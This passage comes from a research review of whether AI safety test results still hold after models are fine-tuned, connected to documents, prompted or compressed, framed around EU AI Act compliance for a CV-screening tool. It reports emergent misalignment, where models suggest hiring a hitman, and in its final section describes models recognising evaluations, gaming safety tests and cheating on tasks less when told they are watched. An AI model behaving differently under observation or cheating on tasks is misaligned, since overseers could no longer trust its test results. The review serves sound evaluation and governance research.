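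The objection is sound when applied to the word "trustworthy". The maker of the CV tool decides what risk is acceptable, and the applicants bear it. Applicants may care less about the average error rate than about whether a person will read their CV and whether they can challenge a rejection. Still, a regulator has to decide which products companies may sell, and no useful product is free of risk. The Act would be easier to defend if it promised only that companies had reduced certain risks to a stated level, and also required them to explain why that level was fair to the people affected.

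Ferrario offers a more exact alternative, in which a provider documents a system's commitments and measures how well the system meets them over time. Two systems count as the same only if they have the same function, commitments and measured level of performance. By this test, the CV tool and the CV-writing app are different systems even if they contain the same model, so evidence about one does not automatically count for the other. Ferrario finds no such test in the Act for stand-alone high-risk systems. The proposal would not settle who should choose the commitments, but an applicant or a court could see what the provider had promised.

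### What each party would have to supply

A convincing case for a product built on someone else's model would need contributions from several parties:

- **The model provider** would supply the claims it makes for a specific version and the assumptions behind each one. It would break test results down by language, task and affected group, with the number of tests in each, and disclose known failures. For any claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, it would state which tools, time and expertise the testers had. It would also document the relevant decisions in training and give notice of updates.
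- **The downstream provider** would define the product's purpose and check the model provider's assumptions against its own prompt, data and tools. It would test accuracy and fairness on the finished product, add checks that do not share the model's weaknesses, and write the argument that connects all this to its claim. It would repeat the affected parts after any significant change.
- **Suppliers of other components**, such as filters, databases and hosting services, would state what their component changes in the model's inputs or outputs, and keep logs that allow the downstream provider to trace a fault.
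- **The deployer** would supply the facts of actual use. An employer would report who applies, how long recruiters spend on each CV, how often they overrule the tool, and which groups it rejects more often.
- **Independent assessors** would supply a challenge to the argument as well as to the test results, with enough access to run their own tests on both the model and the product.
- **The authorities** would supply a common minimum for acceptable risk in uses such as hiring, and a way to compare failures across products so that a shared cause in the model comes to light.

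## Whether safety results survive when a model is adapted

A downstream provider rarely uses a model exactly as its developer tested it. The provider may fine-tune the model on its own data, give it standing instructions, connect it to a collection of documents, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Any of these changes could make the developer's test results out of date. Researchers check for this by testing a model, changing it as a downstream provider would, and testing it again.

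Most of these experiments give the model harmful requests, such as to write malware or a death threat, and count how often it helps. The maker of the CV tool needs to know more than this, since a model could still refuse to write malware but become less fair to applicants. But refusals are a good test case, because developers train models carefully to refuse, and a company that adapts a model for ordinary work does not intend to change this.

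### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data contain nothing harmful. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on general questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. A company that fine-tunes a model to write polite emails may not expect this, so it may never check whether the safeguards still work.

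Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated this kind of experiment many times to see how stable the results were. They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 14,624 examples from one of two public datasets, Dolly or Alpaca, and ran every combination five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and another language model judged whether it had fulfilled them.

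Every combination fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests, but the size of the increase was much less certain. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Even without retraining, the same model rebuked the user when asked to insult Asian students, then wrote a xenophobic attack when the researchers repeated the request. A company that trains once and tests once could therefore get a result that a second attempt would not reproduce.

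The researchers also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions. Harmful responses rose far less than after training on answers written by people, and with the Dolly dataset they fell at first. This suggests that most of the increase comes from the unfamiliar content of the data rather than the mechanics of training.

In a smaller experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to fulfil unsafe requests after the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They think OpenAI adds safeguards during or after training, but could not see what these were. The finding from the open models may therefore not apply to companies that fine-tune through a provider's service, although those companies can't tell what the safeguards cover either.

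### When two benchmarks disagree

A company normally keeps whichever version of a model does its job best, so Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, selected models in the same way. They fine-tuned four open models on five datasets, four of which have answers that software can check. They then asked 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks, and a model called Llama Guard judged the replies. For the four checkable tasks, these are the percentages of harmful replies from the most accurate version of each model:

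| Model | Before fine-tuning | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. The two largest increases are misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to safety questions with little more than a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The models had lost the ability to answer properly, which is a serious fault in a product but is different from giving unsafe answers.

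The choice of benchmark also changed the conclusion. After training on school maths, Llama 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 clearly harmful requests. Both tests used the same judge. A provider could truthfully publish either result, and a customer who saw only one would draw the wrong general conclusion.

The two Canadian studies also had different results for longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful responses increased or stayed level with each further pass through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually declined in the first two passes and then recovered. This may be partly because the first team counted fulfilled requests, while the second mainly counted harmful replies. Safe advice in response to a dangerous question is neither a refusal nor harmful. For Llama 1B, the two measures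 often moved in opposite directions.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, measured both the damage from fine-tuning and a possible remedy. They tested five models, which they count as five families although three are versions of Qwen. They fine-tuned each one separately on four routine tasks, such as sorting news by topic, with 9,000 examples per task. Their measure is the attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful instructions from three public benchmarks that produced a harmful answer. Averaged over the tasks and benchmarks, the rates were:

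| Model | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | With SafeGene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 43 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41 | 51 | 29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 | 42 | 33 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37 | 40 | 36 |
| Average | 32.21 | 39.91 | 28.44 |

The average rose by nearly eight points, but the models differed a lot. GLM-4-9B hardly changed, and Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on yes/no reading questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had found that the closely related Llama 8B became less safe after training on the same dataset.

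SafeGene is a small set of extra parameters that a developer adds to a fine-tuned model. The researchers trained these parameters to make a deliberately weakened copy of a safe model behave like the original. They kept the parts that responded most strongly to harmful requests. For each new fine-tuned model, they adjusted only one number per selected layer, using a few safety examples. The models' accuracy on their tasks stayed at about 90%.

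This result is promising for a company that updates its model often, because it can reuse most of the repair. However, the company needs access to the weights, and the extra parameters fit only models with a compatible architecture. Wang and colleagues tested single text requests and did not test tool use or longer conversations. The repaired models still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the requests, and Qwen3-1.7B remained less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

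Even that figure depends heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues had a second AI model judge a sample of answers from Qwen2.5-7B. It classified 80 of the 2,400 answers produced after fine-tuning as harmful, or about 3%, while the main judge had put the rate at 43%. Under both judges, harmful answers became more common after fine-tuning and less common with SafeGene, so the direction of these effects is more credible than either judge's estimate of the rate.

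Repairs can also make a model less useful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, an older method that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model away from its safety training. In the safest version of Llama 8B, the share of harmful replies fell from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy in maths fell from 68% to 50%. Another version kept almost all the accuracy, and 3.2% of its replies were harmful. A maker that tests several versions for both safety and accuracy can avoid much of the loss of accuracy.

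### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, it suggested that a bored user take expired medicines and that an unhappy wife hire a hitman. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none of the original model's answers. With GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

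In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. A model that learns to give people dangerous code without warning them may learn a more general pattern of harming the people it is supposed to help.

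The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that repeated only a refusal benchmark could conclude that nothing had changed. It would also need to ask the model harmless, open questions on subjects outside the company's business.

Some companies will train a model on bad advice by mistake, though few would do so deliberately. The closest evidence comes from research cited by Betley and colleagues, in which training on incorrect material written by people also caused broad misalignment, although many of the answers were also incoherent. Checking the data may not always help. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from sequences generated by a misaligned version of GPT-4.1. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.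 A company that buys model-generated training data therefore has reason to ask which model produced it.

#### How often it happens

Later research suggests that emergent misalignment is less common than the first results implied. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained separate versions of 12 open models on flawed and secure code. They compared each model's two versions on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how to treat a friend after a betrayal. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three others did in one. Larger models were more susceptible, and the two that became misaligned in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters.

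They also point out that the original 20% came from eight questions that the researchers chose for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. So 20% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would notice the effect, though this doesn't mean the effect isn't real.

The subject of the training data made a big difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned by their measure. They suggest this is because medical advice is closer in meaning to questions about harm and safety. If they are right, a company in health or law should worry more about errors in its training data than a company that formats invoices.

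Two studies disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write flawed code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop in time and keep at least 90% of the new skill. With the medical data, they could not prevent misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had studied a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and concluded that misalignment and the skill were too closely connected for early stopping to be a simple solution.

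Early stopping is worth trying, but a company would have to test its own model at several points during training. It should also be cautious about declaring a version safe. Schreiber and Goldstein accepted a version if they found no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, and that test could miss a small effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor features of the training data could produce or remove the effect. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of the improvement depended on the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for the same answers vary substantially depending on the judge, and that existing tests do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It proposes measuring eight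 kinds of bad behaviour separately and comparing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

It may eventually be possible to predict the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's alignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the internal signals that test questions produced in a model before fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A model provider could in principle use such a method to warn customers which behaviours fine-tuning might damage. Most customers could not do this themselves, because an API does not normally expose the signals.

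### Connecting a model to documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and can reduce invented facts. One might also expect a model that draws on reliable documents to be safer.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that it often is not. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five passages from English Wikipedia. Eight models behaved very differently with documents, and most of these became less safe. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. Dangerous passages explain only part of the increase, because about 95% of the sets of passages contained no harmful answer, according to two AI judges:

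| Model | Unsafe answers without documents (%) | With safe documents (%) | With unsafe documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Sometimes the models put harmless information to harmful use. For example, one used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to produce advice on evading pursuit. In other cases they added dangerous knowledge of their own, although they were told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training prepares a model to refuse a bare question but not to handle a request to summarise sources. Gemma-7B's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model was poor at using documents and often refused harmless questions too.

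*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested possible reasons why adding documents to a model's input can make it less safe. Five small open models received 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, or with random harmless documents. All five were least safe when a document contained the answer. They were safest with random documents, so a longer input alone does not cause the problem. Documents on the same topic but without the answer clearly increased harm only in Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly increased it in Phi-4.

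This partly conflicts with the earlier study, in which safe documents made most models worse. The two studies mostly used different models. An and colleagues also changed the instructions when they added documents, so the documents may not have caused the whole effect. Some passages that their judges considered safe may also have contained a usable detail, which would make them more like the later study's documents that contained the answer.

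The studies agree that a good safety result without documents does not guarantee one with them, which is the finding that matters most to a downstream provider. Testing without documents may not even identify the safest model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that Qwen was the third safest of their five models without documents and the least safe when a document contained the answer. They tested only the models' own safeguards, in a single run, whereas a commercial product would normally add filters.

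### Instructions and compression

Standing instructions can also change the outcome of a test. Betley and colleagues found that adding an instruction to answer in JSON, a format that software can read, made their misaligned version of GPT-4o give more misaligned answers. The format resembled the code in the model's training data. The CV tool might well use JSON to pass scores to the recruiter's screen, so its maker should not rely on tests in ordinary conversation.

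In the retrieval experiments, it made almost no difference whether the instructions allowed a model to use its own knowledge as well as the documents. Examples in the prompt can have a larger effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research in which examples of bad medical or security advice produced misaligned answers 2–17% of the time without any fine-tuning, while examples of flawed code had no effect.

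Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, and a 2-bit weight only four. According to Fraser and colleagues, experiments by Kumar and colleagues in 2024 suggested that 2-bit compression makes a model more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit compression. Fraser and colleagues used 4-bit compression in training, including in the runs where the model learned from its own answers and changed little. Moderate compression therefore probably did not cause most of the decline they saw, but they did not test its effect separately. A maker should not assume that a compressed model is safe just because it is still accurate.

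### Which changes matter most

The content of a change seems to matter more than its size. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned, while training it on a similar amount of secure code did not. Training on the same questions did much more damage when the answers were new than when they were the model's own. In retrieval, the largest increases in harm came from documents that contained a dangerous answer.

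Fine-tuning on harmless data has smaller and less regular effects. It often weakens safeguards but strengthens them in some models, and the result depends on the model, the task and the judge. There is too little evidence to say whether instructions or moderate compression affect safeguards more or less than harmless fine-tuning does. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old compared with those that companies build on in late 2026, and emergent misalignment was stronger in larger models, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models are less affected.

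### Deciding when old results no longer apply

The Commission's one-third computing test, which decides when a company becomes the provider of a model it has modified, would miss every change described here. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens, the training would have taken about:

6 × (6.71 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (5.4 × 10⁶ tokens) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

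This is about 1/1,500 of the lower of the test's two substitute thresholds, and the model began to change after about a fifth of the training. Giving a model new instructions or documents requires no training, so no threshold based on training compute could detect it.

A trigger based on the amount of computing used still has the advantage of not depending on a benchmark or a judge. A trigger based on behaviour measures what people care about, but the company has to change the model and test it before it knows whether the trigger applies.

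*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two behaviour-based ways to measure how far a modified model differs from the original. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

The method they prefer compares ability profiles. An evaluator rates both models in four areas of ability and adds up the differences. If the original scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the modified model scores 5, 3, 4 and 4, the distance between them is 2. The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded some threshold.

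The other method compares answers to individual questions, usually multiple-choice ones, and corrects for the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 90%, the score is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected from unrelated models.

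The ability profile makes sense for deciding whether a model is new, but it is badly suited to deciding whether old safety results still apply. If a model lost its willingness to refuse but kept all its abilities, the distance between its old and new profiles would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that tendencies can change while abilities stay the same, and leave a profile of tendencies to future work. Comparing individual answers could detect such a change if the questions were about safety, but this method works best with multiple-choice questions, and harmful requests are mostly open-ended.

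They regard the threshold as a policy decision and do not set one. They also suggest running experiments to find indicators that are easier to measure. A regulator could compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how each one's behaviour changes, and see whether the number of bits predicts the change. This is a good idea because it would test an indicator before the law relied on it. The European Commission (2025) said the wider series of studies had informed its guidelines for model providers, but the guidelines kept the simpler computing test.

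Using behaviour-based triggers also requires permission to test the model. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of the benchmark's questions, and the researchers had to drop ten questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. If regulators or buyers expect downstream providers to repeat safety tests, model providers will have to allow those tests.

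The best solution is probably to treat legal status and old evidence as separate questions. A computing threshold is tolerable for deciding who has a model provider's paperwork. For safety evidence, a change outside the conditions of the original test should mean that the result no longer counts until somebody has checked it again. The amount of checking can depend on the change:

| Change to the CV tool | What its maker should check |
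|---|---|
| New hardware or storage format | That the outputs are identical |
| New fine-tuning data | Fairness, harmful requests and open questions outside recruitment |
| New collection of documents | The same requests with and without the documents |
| New instructions or output format | Fairness and safety in the exact format the product uses |
| Stronger compression | Safety and fairness as well as accuracy |

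The maker also has to decide how large a difference matters. It should run the tests several times on the original model, with the product's instructions, to see how much the results vary by chance. If it fine-tunes the model, it should repeat the training with different seeds where it can afford to. Fraser and colleagues paid $17 to $38 per run to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, so the expense is modest for a small model. For a large one, the maker may have to rely on a single run and allow a wider margin for error.

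## Whether test scores predict performance in real use

A model can do worse in a product than in its developer's tests even if nobody has changed it. Developers usually test a model with complete questions, often in English, and grade its answers directly. In a product, users leave things out of their questions, the software adds its own text, and somebody else decides what to do with the answer.

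### Medical advice with a person in between

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared what models can do alone with what people achieve when they use them. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the UK's National Health Service.

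Each participant read up to two of ten short stories about a person with symptoms. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each story, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group, and also gave every story directly to each model 60 times:

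| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

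The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. All four groups chose the right action about equally often, around 43% of the time.

#### Where the exchange broke down

Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they were given the full story.

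An even larger loss came when participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct. Their choices were therefore only slightly more accurate than the model's full list.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

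#### Why simulated users did not help

Testing with people is slow, so developers often use exam questions or have a second model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried both. They selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the stories given to users. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching story.

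In the simulation, a language model was given the story, played the patient and consulted one of the three models. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, almost the same as the models alone (56%) and well above what people achieved. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

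If the simulation had predicted the human results exactly, a line relating the two would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of action, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. This is probably because a model playing a patient has the full story in its input and passes on the relevant parts, while a real person may not know which symptoms matter.

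#### How far the result reaches

The participants were not ill, and people who are frightened or in pain might behave differently. The stories covered common conditions, and the researchers used a plain chat window instead of a medical product. An app that asked about symptoms in a fixed order and gave one clear recommendation might avoid much of the loss.

The three models are also old, as the data come from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. A newer model that asks better follow-up questions could reduce the first loss, but people would still pick the wrong suggestion unless the model also made its advice easier to judge.

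The problem also affects experts. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians reasoned about diagnoses with or without a language model. The model did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays.

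Recruiters who use the CV tool are in the same position. Even if the model ranks applicants well, the employer gets a good shortlist only if recruiters can tell when to accept or overrule the ranking. The maker cannot judge that ability from the ranking's accuracy.

### Hiring prompts with ordinary detail

Tests of hiring bias often give a model only a CV, a job title and a request for a decision. Karvonen and Marks reported in 2025 that such bare prompts can make a model look fairer than it is in use. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open ones, then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

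With these details, differences in interview rates between otherwise comparable candidates reached 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, but their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the difference. The models could also infer race from a candidate's college, so hiding names would not be enough.

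Karvonen and Marks largely removed the bias by finding the internal signals that correlated with race and sex and neutralising them while the model ran. The remaining differences were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. But a company using a closed model through an API cannot use this method.

This result is a serious problem for model-level tests of fairness, because the model's developer does not know the details that brought out the bias. The maker of the CV tool knows only slightly more. It writes the prompt, but each employer adds its own name, values and job descriptions, so the maker's test before sale may not cover the text its customers will use. The maker would need to repeat the test with descriptions from a range of employers.

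#### A small difference in scores can matter at the cut-off

The instruction to accept only the top 10% also shows why it matters what a test measures. Suppose a model's scores for men and women are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and women's scores average one point higher. A provider that promised an average difference of no more than one point in 100 would have kept its promise.

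| Share of men above the cut-off | Share of women above the cut-off | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 1.08 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.19 |

At a strict cut-off, women would be 19% more likely than men to reach the shortlist, although the average scores hardly differ. A test should therefore measure who gets onto the shortlist as well as the average score. This calculation does not explain why the extra details created bias in the experiments.

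### Does bias in a model predict bias in an application?

Researchers asked this question before chat assistants existed. They distinguished intrinsic bias, such as a model associating "nurse" more closely with women than with men, from extrinsic bias, which appears when a finished application treats groups differently.

In 2021 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared intrinsic measures of bias with measures of bias in applications across hundreds of trained models. The intrinsic measures came from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that software can calculate how similar they are. The applications included detecting hate speech and working out which person a pronoun refers to. The researchers found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages, so a developer that chose the model with the least intrinsic bias could end up with a more biased application.

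Steed and colleagues went further in 2022 by reducing the intrinsic bias in a language model before fine-tuning it on two tasks, detecting toxic comments and identifying people's occupations from their biographies. This did little to make the finished classifiers fairer. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than bias in the original model did.

By contrast, Jin and colleagues reported in 2021 that if a developer first fine-tuned a model to be less biased, applications that others later trained from it were also less biased. Their tasks also included hate speech and occupations, so the tasks alone do not explain the different results. The type of intervention may explain them, because Jin and colleagues reduced bias in how the upstream model performed a task, which is closer to the bias they measured afterwards.

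Companies usually give a model instructions without retraining it, so evidence about this practice is the most relevant to current products. Mackraz and colleagues studied it in 2024 with Mistral, Falcon and Llama models. Gender bias in the original models correlated at 0.94 or higher with bias in the same models after prompting, and the correlation remained strong even when the prompt told the model to be fair. However, they used a pronoun task to measure bias in both cases, so their results are stronger evidence that bias persists when the prompt changes than that it carries over from one task to another.

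These studies are reasonably consistent with the idea that a test predicts better the more it resembles the application. Word-association tests are very different from hiring decisions and predicted little about them, while the same task with a different prompt gave similar results. Keeping the task the same is not always enough, however, because Karvonen and Marks found that the result changed when they added realistic details to the prompt.

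The older work may also be more relevant to some hiring tools than its age suggests. Punzi and colleagues explain that a tool can ask a language model for a score, or convert the CV and job description into lists of numbers and calculate their similarity. The second method resembles the technology that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied. Both methods first require software to extract the text from the CV, which is difficult when the layout is unusual. A developer that tests its model on clean text will not find out whether the tool loses part of an applicant's work history at this stage.

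### Safety scores in other languages

The EU has 24 official languages, and a model provider may test mainly in one of them. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade (2026) tested 14 models on harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Each model received 670 requests per language, covering 335 kinds of risk. Another AI model scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

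GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because their providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the model. These scores do not apply to products that use the models without the filters, and the test did not measure how often the filters would block harmless requests. Across the other 12 models, the score for all four languages averaged only 0.03 lower than the score for English. Three of the 12 scored slightly higher on all four languages than on English alone, and two scored the same.

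The published comparison understates the difference, however, because the score for all languages includes English. Each language makes up a quarter of the sample, so one can recover the average for the other three:

other languages = (4 × all languages − English) / 3

| Model | English | All four languages | Other three languages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
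| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the drop is 0.16 instead of 0.12. The average drop for the 12 models rises only to about 0.04. For most of these models, then, the tendency to refuse carried over fairly well from English to the other three languages.

That gives the EU little reassurance. The benchmark leaves out 21 official languages, including Hungarian, Finnish and Maltese. Spanish and Portuguese are probably among the easier cases, because they have hundreds of millions of speakers and a lot of text online. The results also combine three languages into one figure, which could hide a larger drop in one of them. The requests were machine-translated, and the same AI judge assessed every language, so part of any difference could come from how well that judge handles Japanese.

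For some models, the wording of the requests had a larger effect than the language. Naphade rewrote the requests of an earlier benchmark, AIR-BENCH 2024, to make them more realistic, and opened some with an appeal to authority. On the English requests, Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and its rank fell from fourth to ninth among the 14 models. The new set also covers 21 more kinds of risk, so wording may not account for the whole change. Even so, a company choosing a model by its safety ranking would have chosen differently depending on which version of the benchmark it used.

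A refusal score is also a poor measure of how well a model does ordinary work. In the category for automated decision-making, nine of the 12 models that answered for themselves scored below 0.10, which means they nearly always did what the user asked. The maker of a CV tool wants the model to carry out its requests, and to be as accurate with a Hungarian CV as with an English one. To test that accuracy, the maker would need CVs that real applicants wrote in Hungarian.

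### When a model recognises a test

All the tests described so far rely on a model treating a test like ordinary work. Models increasingly notice signs that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well the product behaves in real use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports on the institute's own tests of models before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

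The 96% figure shows that the model almost always raised the possibility in this test, but not that it was sure or that it acted differently as a result. We would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion during real work. If it also wondered about a test in 96% of ordinary tasks, the suspicion would not distinguish tests from products, and the model might behave much the same in both. If it did so in only 5% of ordinary tasks, the testers would have been observing the model in a state that customers rarely see.

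Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness (the ability to recognize a test) to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

#### Does it change what the model does?

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The size and direction of the effect are much less clear.

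The best comparison with real use is Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied six models acting as agents on long tasks at OpenAI. It compared how the models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in production. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests, so a customer who relied on those results would have underestimated how safely the agents behaved in use.

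The models' wrong guesses about a test's purpose may explain the gap, which was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. When the researchers told models only that they were in a test, performance did not change significantly. When they told models the correct purpose, performance moved substantially in one direction, and when they gave a wrong purpose, it moved substantially in the other.

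A smaller experiment seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Fable models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may be closer to Hsu and Arnesen's than it first appears.

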